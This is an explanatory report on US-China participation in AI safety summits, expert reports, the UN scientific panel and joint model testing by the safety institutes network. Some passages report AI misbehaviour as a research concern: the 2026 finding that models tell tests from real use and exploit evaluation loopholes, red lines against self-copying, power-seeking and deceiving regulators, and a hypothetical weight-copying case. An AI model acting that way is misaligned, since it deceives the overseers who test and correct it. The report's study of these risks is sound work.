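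On 1 November, the first day, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration (UK government, 2023). New Zealand joined a year later. The signatories said they were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", intentional or not. They said the developers of unusually powerful systems had a particularly strong responsibility, which included testing them.

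The governments agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to each develop their own policies, including ways to evaluate models and tools for testing them. In the UK government's text, they also resolved to support an "internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety". China and the United States had therefore both endorsed, on paper, something fairly close to a neutral technical forum. But the signatories named no institution to run the network, set no date for starting it, and accepted that their approaches might differ with national circumstances.

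The second day was more selective. The programme in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists two parallel meetings. Sunak would convene a small group of governments, companies and experts, while his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, would reconvene her foreign counterparts to agree next steps. The governments due at Sunak's first session included the United States, France, Germany, Italy and Australia, with Japan, South Korea and Singapore joining by video, according to The National's *Rishi Sunak to lead talks at first AI safety summit* (2023). The EU and the United Nations were also due to take part, and developers would join for the second session.

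Sunak's group produced the plan for testing models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the EU as participants: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It also lists ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and France's Mistral. Alibaba and Tencent were on the summit's guest list but are not among these ten companies.

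These participants went much further than the declaration's signatories. They agreed to collaborate on testing the next generation of models against national security, safety and societal risks, both before and after release. Each government would ensure that outside evaluators examined the frontier models developed in its country, and would work where appropriate with governments that had "aligned interests and relevant capabilities". The participants planned to develop shared testing methods and to explore lending staff to one another. They would also share results, when it was safe, with other countries where the developer would deploy the model.

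That plan begins to answer who tests a model and who sees the results, but its terms suit allies. The phrase "aligned interests" excludes rivals almost by definition. Under the rule on results, a government has a weaker claim to know about a model that its own citizens cannot use, even though attackers abroad could use that model against them. The participants did say they would seek to work with more countries, and they mentioned helping developing countries build the capability to test.

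Even within the group, some governments were keener than others. According to the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo promised that the US institute would work "in lockstep" with the British one, and Singapore agreed to build evaluation tools with it. Germany said only that it was interested in the new British institute and looked forward to exploring cooperation.

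Accounts differ on where China's delegate was on 2 November. The Chinese science ministry said the next day that Wu had attended a ministerial meeting, but Britain had not listed China among the "like-minded" participants, and Wu was missing from the handshakes and the group photograph (The Japan Times, 2023). Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023) treats this as the meeting Sunak chaired. According to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*, however, the hosts invited China only to the ministerial meeting. Two meetings ran in parallel, so Wu may have been in Donelan's meeting rather than Sunak's.

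Britain's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, had said the day before that some sessions were for like-minded countries, "so it might not be appropriate for China to join". Reuters reported speculation that Britain wanted to show a united front when China did not back the testing plan. It also noted that Wu was junior to the others at the meeting. The Chinese ministry declined to say why China had not agreed to the plan.

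It is unclear whether Britain ever offered the joint testing plan to China, but the British accounts suggest that it did not. Sunak's closing speech, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), credited the plan to "like-minded governments and AI companies", and the UK government's summary as chair refers to the participants' "existing close partnership". If China never had the chance to join, its absence is weak evidence of whether it would accept joint testing, but does show that the allies preferred to begin without it. Earlier in his speech, Sunak had said that a serious strategy must start by engaging all the leading AI powers.

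The chair's summary shows that fewer countries agreed to take part as the work became more practical. Every country present welcomed the scientific report that Yoshua Bengio was to lead, but only "a number of countries" agreed to state-led testing. Participants also raised more ambitious ideas for later summits, including government testing of models early in training, well before release, and "gates" that would require developers to prove certain models safe before deployment. Rivals would find both especially hard to accept from each other, because a model in training is among a developer's most valuable secrets.

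### Seoul: China in the room but not on the statement

The hosts of the Seoul summit kept the two-level arrangement. Sunak and the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, chaired a leaders' session by video on 21 May 2024, and ministers met in person the next day. CSIS reports that the hosts used the same invitation list as at Bletchley and again invited China only to the ministerial meeting.

The leaders who agreed the Seoul Declaration represented exactly the ten countries and the EU that had backed the Bletchley testing plan. They cited that plan in an annex, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), and called for cooperation "based in openness, transparency, and reciprocity". The institutes' network grew from this agreement, so its likely members had already chosen one another at a session for like-minded governments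 before it started. The wider group at Bletchley, which included China, had resolved to support an inclusive research network, but nobody at Seoul appears to have pursued that promise on China's behalf.

China did take part in the ministers' session. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists the Chinese government, Tencent and the Chinese Academy of Sciences as participants. The UK government said that representatives of China's government, universities, companies and civil society attended in person and joined the discussions on safety. The day's programme was more technical than anything on the official agenda in Paris. According to *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), participants were to present the work of national safety institutes, discuss the practices needed to make AI safe and explore more cooperation among experts.

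Chinese officials therefore had an official opportunity to hear and ask about the Western institutes' work. They did not sign the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), which names ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU. The British list of participants covers only 20 governments, and China is the only one whose ministers did not sign.

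The statement was more specific than the Bletchley Declaration. Ministers agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risk, meaning the points at which a model's capabilities become too dangerous without safeguards. Their two examples were a model that could meaningfully help people outside government develop or use chemical or biological weapons, and a model that could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself. Governments hoped to discuss proposals at the Paris summit, but the Paris declaration contains no thresholds.

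It is unclear why China did not sign. The UK government gave no reason in its announcement and said it looked forward to "continued engagement with China". One possible reason is that ministers planned to share evaluation datasets through their safety institutes, and China did not yet have a body that it presented as a counterpart, though several countries without well-known institutes did sign, including Chile and Rwanda. China may also have objected to the thresholds, or to signing a text largely shaped by a group that had twice met without it. The latter objection would fit what Chinese experts said in Paris about Western control of testing.

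### A Chinese company signs the safety commitments

One Chinese developer, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), was among the first 16 signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in a database of AI policies, also lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and South Korea's Samsung as signatories. Tencent attended the summit but did not sign.

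The companies promised more than most governments have. According to the UK government, they agreed to publish safety frameworks and, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce. But a government cannot easily hold a rival's companies to this promise, because each company decides what counts as an unacceptable risk, tests its own model and judges the results, without giving any outside body access.

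The promise to publish a framework is the easiest part to check. As late as December 2025, none of the three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI) had published one, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, an American organisation that tests AI models. Zhipu was by then ten months past its deadline, but so were Mistral, the American developer Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, so missing the deadline was not unique to Chinese companies. Experts hoping to compare how Chinese and American developers measure danger still had no frameworks from the Chinese signatories.

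### New Delhi: everyone signs

The United States and the United Kingdom, which had refused to sign in Paris, both adopted the New Delhi Declaration at the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, as did China and the EU, according to *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026). Russia endorsed it too, according to NewsX's *What Is Delhi AI Declaration*, as did Ukraine, Iran and Myanmar.

Most published totals fall between 86 and 91, and they differ mainly because people counted different things at different times. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that 86 countries and two international organisations had signed, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The state broadcaster's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (News On AIR, 2026) gives the combined total of 88 endorsers. Some outlets reported this as 88 countries, as in ThePrint's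 *AI Summit ends with 88 nations adopting New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The two organisations are presumably the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency, since The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* lists both as endorsers. That article's headline gives a total of 81, but its text quotes the official figure of 88.

Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined after the summit, bringing the total to 91, the figure in Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) gives "89 countries and the EU", which matches this later total if its reporter left out the UN agency. India's official release described a "broad-based global consensus". The Pioneer reported that about 118 countries took part, so at least 30 of them had not endorsed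 the text when the summit closed.

A government can also endorse a summit declaration from its capital without sending anyone to discuss it. Time magazine reported that China was all but absent from New Delhi, although its government endorsed the declaration. The summit fell in the week of the Lunar New Year, China's main holiday, which may partly explain the absence. For technical work, China's absence matters more than its endorsement. Bletchley had far fewer signatories, but its guest list included Chinese officials, scientists and companies, and foreign experts could question them in person.

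The New Delhi declaration is nonbinding, and a government could honour its principles without testing a model or telling anyone else how it does so. The preamble, reprinted by NewsX, states the participants' belief that AI's promise is best realised when "its benefits are shared by humanity". Secure and trusted AI is one of seven pillars, which the Indian hosts called chakras. Others cover economic growth, science, skills and wider access to AI. Vikaspedia's summary of the shared vision includes "advancing AI through accessible, and trustworthy frameworks" and respect for national sovereignty. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) found the week strong on investment and thinner on binding commitments. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* describes the principles as voluntary.

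American support for this text casts some doubt on the usual explanation for the refusal in Paris, which is that the Trump administration reportedly disliked the references to inclusivity. Fortune describes the New Delhi agreement as built around "inclusive, human-centric AI development". Perhaps the Americans minded the word less than people thought, or cared more about the role of the United Nations. The text's language on respecting sovereignty may have helped, and so may India's role as host, since Washington has reasons to stay on good terms with India.

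### The Geneva summit in June 2027

The next summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027 at Palexpo, an exhibition centre in Geneva. Switzerland will hold it back to back with AI for Good, the annual event that the ITU runs with other UN bodies, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda*. The Swiss government's two priorities are AI as a driver of prosperity and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. Its motto for the summit is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". It expects to spend about 6 million Swiss francs, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit*. Albert Rösti, the federal councillor who announced the dates, was confident of success despite the rather small budget, Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026) reported.

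It is still unclear whether the United States and China will attend. The organisers expect governments, international organisations, companies, researchers and civil society groups, but NDTV's account of their plans names no countries. The setting could make attendance more or less likely, because China and many developing countries favour the UN as a place to discuss AI, while Washington reportedly wanted references to the UN removed from the Paris declaration.

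The most promising part of the plan is for after the summit, when Swiss officials want to establish "stable and effective processes for global discussions on AI governance", according to Rediff's *Switzerland To Lead Global AI Governance Discussions In 2027* (2026). Stable processes would help because each host has chosen a new theme. But governance discussions are mainly a job for diplomats, and technical staff would need a standing process of their own.

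### Does a wider signature require a weaker text?

At first glance, the four summits support the suspicion. The number of endorsers roughly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi. Over the same period, governments went from warning of catastrophic harm to endorsing voluntary principles on seven broad subjects. A text for nearly 90 governments, including several at war or under sanctions, probably has to avoid requiring any of them to open its laboratories to another.

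The United States and China both signed at Bletchley, where safety was the whole subject. In Paris, France reduced the safety content, and two of the most important potential signatories, the United States and Britain, did not sign. The host's choice of subject and a change of government in Washington explain who signed at least as much as the number of countries invited does.

The Bletchley Declaration was strong on describing dangers but weak on addressing them. Rivals could agree that a model might help someone make a biological weapon, because agreeing required nothing of them and revealed no secrets. When governments at Bletchley planned actual tests, only ten of the 28 countries took part. The ministers' statement at Seoul was more specific than the Bletchley Declaration and had almost as many signatories. But China, which had signed at Bletchley, did not sign at Seoul, which matters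 if the aim is to include rival powers.

The hosts at Bletchley and Seoul limited who could attend the leaders' sessions before anyone there agreed a text, so China's absence from the testing plan was partly the hosts' choice. It doesn't prove that stronger commitments drive rivals away. The fairest test would be to offer both rivals the same modest technical task, such as comparing how they score a harmless benchmark, and see who accepts. There is no clear record of a summit host trying this.

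The table compares the main texts. For Seoul, it uses the ministers' statement because the hosts did not invite China to the session that produced the leaders' declaration.

| Text | Endorsers | United States | United Kingdom | China | Concrete safety commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined later | Signed | Signed | Signed | Identify shared frontier risks; develop national policies, including evaluation metrics and testing tools |
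| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed | Did not sign | Develop proposals on thresholds for severe risks; share evaluation datasets "as appropriate" |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60; published counts differ | Refused | Refused | Signed | None on model testing; more work on transparency and information integrity |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 88 countries and organisations, later 91 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed | Voluntary principles, with secure and trusted AI as one of seven pillars |

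## Reports and statements written by experts from rival states

American and Chinese researchers have worked on Yoshua Bengio's International AI Safety Report, which came out of the Bletchley summit, but no summit host gave experts from the two countries a model to test together. Experts from rival states have also signed joint statements, drawn up research priorities and written a first assessment for the United Nations. The value of these texts depends on who picked the experts, who decided the wording and what the experts could examine.

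### How the International AI Safety Report is made

The International AI Safety Report reviews existing research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it carries and how developers can reduce them. Its writers do not run tests for it or make policy recommendations. Leaving out recommendations gives governments one less thing to fight over.

Governments take part through an Expert Advisory Panel. According to the UK government's page on the report's procedures, the panel is made up of nominees from countries that Britain invited to Bletchley, as well as representatives of the EU, the OECD and the UN. The nominees include academics and officials.

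Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe how they produced the second full edition. More than 30 writers drafted the chapters and sent early versions to outside specialists. They then sent a combined draft to three sets of reviewers: the advisory panel, a group of senior researchers, and representatives of companies and civil society. The writers considered the comments and incorporated them "where appropriate".

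That phrase leaves the decision with the writers. A Chinese or American nominee can object to a sentence but cannot block it, and Bengio, as chair, has ultimate responsibility for the text. By contrast, governments on the UN's climate panel approve its summary for policymakers line by line, which makes it harder for them to disown it later. The AI report is quicker to produce and harder for a government to water down, but no government has to stand by it, and it carries a disclaimer that the supporting governments do not necessarily share its views.

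Under the procedures, the writers should seek consensus and explain where and why experts disagree. Dissenting views may also appear in the report. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), the interim edition published for the Seoul summit, included a separate section headed "Differing views". The two full editions have no such section, but near the beginning of the first, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), the contributors state that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major".

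The report often describes a dispute without naming who was on each side. In the interim edition, for instance, some experts thought a slowdown in AI progress was by far the most likely outcome, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely. Readers can't tell whether Chinese and American experts disagreed with each other or whether each group was itself divided.

Britain plays a large part in running the process. UK AISI and Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal, provide the secretariat, and the British Crown owns the copyright. Bengio wrote in the interim edition that the UK government had agreed to give the scientists complete independence. Still, most of the writers work at Western institutions. Of those named in 2026, only Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, has a Chinese affiliation.

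### Washington withholds its name

The United States and China both nominated panel members for the first two editions. China did so again for the third.

| Edition | Contributing experts | Nominating countries | China's nominee | United States' nominee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | 75 | 30 | Zeng Yi, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Saif Khan, Department of Commerce |
| First full report, January 2025 | 96 | 30 | Zeng Yi | Saif Khan |
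| Second full report, February 2026 | More than 100 | 29 | China listed | United States not listed |

The United States is the only country that left the list between 2025 and 2026, and it seems to have left late. In a November 2025 update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) still listed 30 countries. By February, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) listed 29. Bengio has since confirmed that the United States commented on earlier versions but declined to back the final one.

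The US government has not explained why, and the Commerce Department, which supplied the previous American nominee, did not respond to a request for comment. The report's subject matter may have played a part. Judging by its reported objections in Paris, the Trump administration would probably have disliked the chapter on losing control of AI, which the writers kept, but welcomed their recent decision to drop environmental impacts and bias and concentrate on risks from the most capable systems. The United States also left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026, so it may have been retreating from international commitments in general.

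Americans still contributed after the decision. Researchers at Stanford, Princeton, MIT and other American universities helped write the 2026 edition, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed it. China's government, by contrast, nominated a panel member, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University served as senior advisers, but the list of company reviewers includes no Chinese developer. Zhipu had reviewed the 2025 edition. The absence of Chinese companies matters for any future testing because they hold the models, which a government nominee cannot provide.

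### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Unlike the International AI Safety Report, the International Dialogues on AI Safety have no official mandate. They are track 2 meetings of Chinese and Western scientists, who gather for a few days and sign a short statement. Bengio, Yao, Zhang and Stuart Russell convened the first in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, an English country house. All four have also worked on the report.

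*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) summarises the Ditchley statement as a call for coordinated global action on AI risks. At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, participants were more specific and proposed red lines: no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks, or deceive its designers or regulators about its dangers.

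In Venice that September, participants backed research on verification and asked states to prepare jointly for AI emergencies and to require developers to show that their systems are safe. At the Shanghai meeting in July 2025, participants took up the red lines again and asked for versions that outsiders could check.

Experts can agree on a red line more easily than on a test for it. Suppose testers give a model a password and access to a second computer, and it copies its own weights across when a user asks it to. One expert might say the model has crossed the red line on copying, while another might object that the user gave approval or that the model would have failed without the password. The Beijing participants did not have to settle such cases to sign their statement, but American and Chinese institutes would have to do so before reporting a joint result.

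The statements are also limited as evidence because scientists who spend several days at a meeting on extreme AI risks probably take those risks seriously already. Their agreement is good evidence that Chinese and Western scientists can share this concern, but weaker evidence of what their colleagues or governments think.

### The Singapore Consensus

In April 2025 researchers from American and Chinese universities, AI companies and other institutions met in Singapore to agree on what safety research the world needed most. The resulting document, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, builds on the International AI Safety Report, and several of the same people worked on both.

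The Singapore Consensus divides AI safety research into three parts. Assessment means measuring how dangerous a system is, development means building systems that behave as intended, and control means monitoring systems after deployment and intervening when something goes wrong. The contributors expected any single protection to fail sometimes, so they wanted research on all three.

They also considered which work competitors would be willing to share. A company or country gives up little by sharing a way to verify claims about a model, a common standard for managing risk or some kinds of risk evaluation, and it gains if others use them. The contributors called these areas of mutual interest. It has more to lose from sharing a technique that would also improve a rival's product. Similarly, aircraft makers compete for the same customers but exchange safety information, because a crash hurts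 confidence in flying generally.

This makes the document more useful to a new forum than a general call for cooperation, since the organisers could start with work that rivals have the least reason to withhold. However, the contributors sorted the research as scientists, and those who decide what a company or government shares may draw the boundary elsewhere. Evaluation research is hard to classify because methods for eliciting a model's capabilities are useful to developers as well as testers. The list of priorities also does not oblige anyone to fund the work or supply a model.

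### A report led from Beijing

Chinese institutions have most of the influence over *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, published in November 2025, whereas British and other Western institutions have most of the influence over the International AI Safety Report. *Advancing a Global Framework* comes from a programme of the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China. The report's co-leads were Zeng Yi, who had been China's nominee to Bengio's panel, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge researcher who criticised the treatment of risk at the Paris summit.

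The list of experts and contributors includes Wendy Hall of the University of Southampton, Anna Abramova of the Moscow State Institute of International Relations, and people from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax. Some contributors only provided comments, so people on the list may not agree with every passage. Everyone in the writing group came from the World Internet Conference, Zeng's Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, or other Chinese research bodies.

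It is more openly political than Bengio's report. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh propose a global system centred on the United Nations, which they describe as a step towards a "community with a shared future for humankind", a phrase closely associated with President Xi's foreign policy. They also criticise unnamed countries for seeking strategic advantage through export controls and "technological blockades", and argue that this zero-sum thinking leaves less room for cooperation. American officials would take this as criticism of the United States and would probably not sign a text that included it.

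The text is less hostile to Western testing than its passage on export controls might suggest. It credits the United States with promoting the international network of safety institutes and lists its joint testing among useful national efforts. It also calls on countries to prepare for major global risks from AI. A Western co-lead may have helped secure that balance, although the published text does not show who argued for what.

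Including foreign experts does not appear to make a text neutral. For both Bengio's report and the Beijing text, the host's institutions did much of the organising or writing, and experts from elsewhere advised. Bengio's writers reduced this problem by leaving out policy recommendations, whereas the Beijing writers made recommendations on the subjects that divide the two governments.

### The UN's scientific panel and its dialogue

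In 2025 the UN General Assembly created the two bodies that the Paris declaration had endorsed: the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, at which governments discuss policy. The secretary-general recommended the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, so they do not speak for their governments.

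The United States forced a recorded vote on the appointments in February 2026. Its representative called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The assembly approved the list by 117 votes to two, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed. Newsday reported that China, Russia and American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour.

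China's representative asked the panel to treat capacity-building, meaning help for countries that lack the skills and equipment to use AI, as a "core issue". Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because it objected to the Russian expert, citing his links to state institutions, including a large state-owned bank. Appointing experts in a personal capacity is legally useful, but it does not stop other governments from asking whom they work for.

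The formula kept Americans on the panel even though their government objected. Its members include Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer from the United States, Jian Wang and Haitao Song from China, and Andrei Neznamov from Russia. Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, co-chair it. When the United States withheld its support from the International AI Safety Report, it no longer had a place on that report's advisory panel. At the UN, a government that objected could vote against the whole list of members but could not remove its own nationals from it.

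Governments could not agree on detailed principles for how the panel should work, so they adopted a vague resolution with no process for setting the panel's rules, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Britain's representative therefore asked the panel's members to decide how they would handle evidence and disagreements, and to publish their procedures.

The panel's first text, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (1 July 2026), presents its findings as a "broad consensus" that no individual is expected to endorse on every point. The panel warns of a growing gap between what AI can do and what people can reliably measure or control. It also reports that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. The co-chairs chose not to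 recommend policies because they feared doing so would politicise the evidence.

A few days later all 193 UN member states met in Geneva for the first session of the dialogue, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a commentary for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. The United States sent working-level officials despite its objections. Katie Strickland, an adviser in the White House science office, spoke about adoption and economic growth. The organisers had collected more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

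China's priorities were therefore closer to the average government's than the safety specialists' were. That helps explain its support for the UN, where many countries share those priorities, but China is not relying on the UN alone. In Shanghai the same month, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and hopes to host.

The dialogue has so far consisted only of discussion, and Tanner and colleagues report that some experts at a private meeting found it abstract. It will meet again in New York in May 2027 and draw on the panel's next annual report. The panel also plans shorter briefs on the environment, child safety and how well existing rules work. Its term runs until 2029, but governments have authorised only one more session of the dialogue.

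### Agreement without access to the models

All of these texts rely on information that someone else chose to publish. For example, work on the first full edition of Bengio's report ended on 5 December 2024, and OpenAI announced early test results for a new model, o3, before the report was published. Bengio added a note saying that the scores were a large advance and that readers should keep this in mind when reading the report's risk assessments. He had no public information about how o3 performed in real use. The 30 governments that had nominated advisers did not gain access to the model by doing so.

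Experts from rival states can agree about published results more easily than they can agree to exchange models. An American and a Chinese scientist can review the same paper on AI and cyberattacks without revealing secrets or asking a company or ministry for permission. This is a good reason to start with reviews of evidence, but it also means we can infer little from a successful review about whether the same people could run an evaluation together.

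Test results may be becoming less reliable. Bengio and colleagues found in 2026 that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A model might behave carefully during testing and differently after release. Reviewers cannot check for this from a final score alone. Someone with access to the model would have to vary the test, read the model's intermediate reasoning and compare its behaviour in each setting.

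The UN panel's members similarly describe the bodies needed for independent assessments as "embryonic", and write that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. During the same week in Geneva, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a Chinese government research institute, invited organisations worldwide to pool their evaluation resources. This invitation at least concerned testing, but developers would still control access to their models even if organisations shared benchmarks.

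### Have these texts changed official ones?

Agreement among scientists may not change what governments do, and most of the statements have no clear link to a law or treaty. The International AI Safety Report has the strongest case for such a link. California's SB 53, a state law on the most advanced AI models, requires developers to report safety incidents in four categories. Those provisions draw partly on the international report, according to the experts whose discussion Tanner and colleagues summarise, and also on a report that California commissioned itself.

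The same experts said that Chinese AI law contains the report's three categories of risk: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. If so, a non-binding report with a Canadian chair and a British secretariat has influenced how Chinese officials classify AI risks. But the speakers are anonymous and the summary does not identify the law, so the claim needs checking against the Chinese text.

The unofficial dialogues may have influenced the ministers who met in Seoul. Three of the concerns raised in Beijing (self-copying, deception and help with weapons) reappeared two months later in the ministers' examples of severe risk, though these ideas were already circulating among safety researchers and companies. China did not sign the Seoul statement, so its government never formally accepted the wording that most resembled what Chinese scientists had signed.

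Official documents in the two countries may have had much in common anyway. Siddiqui and colleagues collected 44 government and company documents from the United States and China in April 2024 and read them in their original languages. They coded passages by the risk or policy described, then judged how closely the two countries' positions matched. They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy, and strong overlap on concerns such as reliability and transparency. The coding involved judgement, and the team did not formally measure how consistently its members coded the passages.

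Those documents predate every text discussed here except the first two statements from the International Dialogues. The experts were therefore partly building on concerns that officials and companies in both countries had already expressed, which makes their agreement less surprising and perhaps easier for governments to use. However, in January 2025 Trump revoked one of the main American documents in the comparison, President Biden's executive order on AI.

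## Joint model testing by the network of safety institutes

Experts who write reports for governments depend on results that other people publish, but the safety institutes' network has produced its own. In three exercises between late 2024 and mid-2025, its members chose tests, ran models and compared ways to score the replies. The exercises showed that governments have to settle many details before they can trust the same score, and that the institute that runs the software can gain a lot of control. China is not a member, so the exercises cannot show whether rivals would work together in this way.

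### Ten members and no published entry rules

Leaders at the Seoul summit announced plans for the network in May 2024, and its members first met in San Francisco that November. The ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy backed the Seoul Declaration but have no institute of their own in the network, though the European Union does. Kenya joined although it was not part of the Seoul group.

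CAISI and UK AISI rely on developers' consent, but the EU's AI Office enforces the AI Act, so it can demand documents from developers and fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. A government thinking of joining the network would want to know whether a shared test result could be used in an enforcement case.

The network does not appear to have published any rules for admitting members or observers. Having a safety institute is evidently not enough to get in. India announced one in January 2025 and is not a member, although the network has since tested models in Hindi and Telugu. It is unclear whether India ever asked to join. A rival state that asked to join would have no published criteria to meet, or to cite if the members turned it down.

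In December 2025 UK AISI became the network's coordinator, and the members dropped "safety" from the network's name, as the British and American institutes had done with their own names earlier that year. The new name emphasizes measurement and may sound less political to outsiders, but there is no sign that the members changed who could join.

### The pilot: one public model and three easy tests

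In October and November 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers ran the same open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on three existing benchmarks. GSM8K covers school-level maths, SQuAD2.0 covers reading comprehension of short passages, and MMMLU covers general knowledge. The testers used MMMLU in fourteen languages.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes acknowledged in its report on the pilot that the first two benchmarks were probably "saturated", meaning that good models score too close to the top for the results to distinguish them. The members used them anyway because they wanted to learn how to run a benchmark together and cared little about the scores. Their technical staff met every week, and each team wrote down the choices it made.

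*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines what each institute did in the network's exercises. It reports that the American team ran the fourteen-language test and that the model did far better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. The other seven members gave "input" to the pilot, but the network's report does not name them or describe what they contributed.

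This exercise posed about as little risk as joint testing can, because the model and the questions were public and a school maths problem reveals nothing about weapons or power grids. American and Chinese institutes could run almost the same exercise if they wanted to start small.

### When two institutes get different scores

Three governments have reason to spend weeks on tests that good models pass easily, because they need a way to find out why their scores differ when they test the same model.

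Suppose two institutes each give one model 200 tasks. The first records 120 successes, or 60%, and the second records 132, or 66%. Each score is partly luck, because a model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. If we treat the two runs as independent, the standard error of the gap (its typical size from chance alone) is

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 200 + 0.66 × 0.34 / 200) ≈ 0.048, or about 4.8 percentage points.

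The 6-point gap is only 1.25 times its standard error. Even if the two institutes were measuring the same thing, they would see a gap at least this large roughly one time in five. Each would need about 500 tasks before a 6-point gap became hard to attribute to chance.

The institutes' scores may differ by chance, or because the institutes used different elicitation methods or temperatures (temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is). If several of these differed at once, the institutes can't separate the causes using the final scores alone. To do that, they have to agree on the settings beforehand and then change one at a time.

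The two institutes can learn more by comparing results task by task. If both used the same 200 tasks, the first might record a 60% success rate and the second 66%. If the second institute's run succeeded on 20 tasks that the first failed, and failed on 8 that the first passed, the standard error of the gap falls to about 2.6 points, and chance becomes a poor explanation for it. If those numbers are instead 50 and 38, the totals are the same, but the standard error is about 4.7 points and the gap could easily be due to chance. Rivals who exchanged only their total scores could not tell these cases apart, so a useful exchange has to include the results for each task.

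### February 2025: the same questions in ten languages

The pilot's questions have known right answers, but testers in the second exercise had the harder task of deciding whether a reply was safe. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second exercise, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). This summary is dated Paris, 11–12 February, which overlaps with the last day of the AI Action Summit.

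The language tests are the better documented half of the exercise. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) describes the members' tests of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The full set had 699 prompts, of which 251 were jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards). The rest concerned privacy, intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime.

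Staff at the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts from English or checked machine translations of them. Singapore's institute then ran both models in all ten languages on Moonshot, its open-source testing software. A third language model marked each reply as acceptable or not. People fluent in each language marked the same replies, and their marks overrode the automated ones where the two differed.

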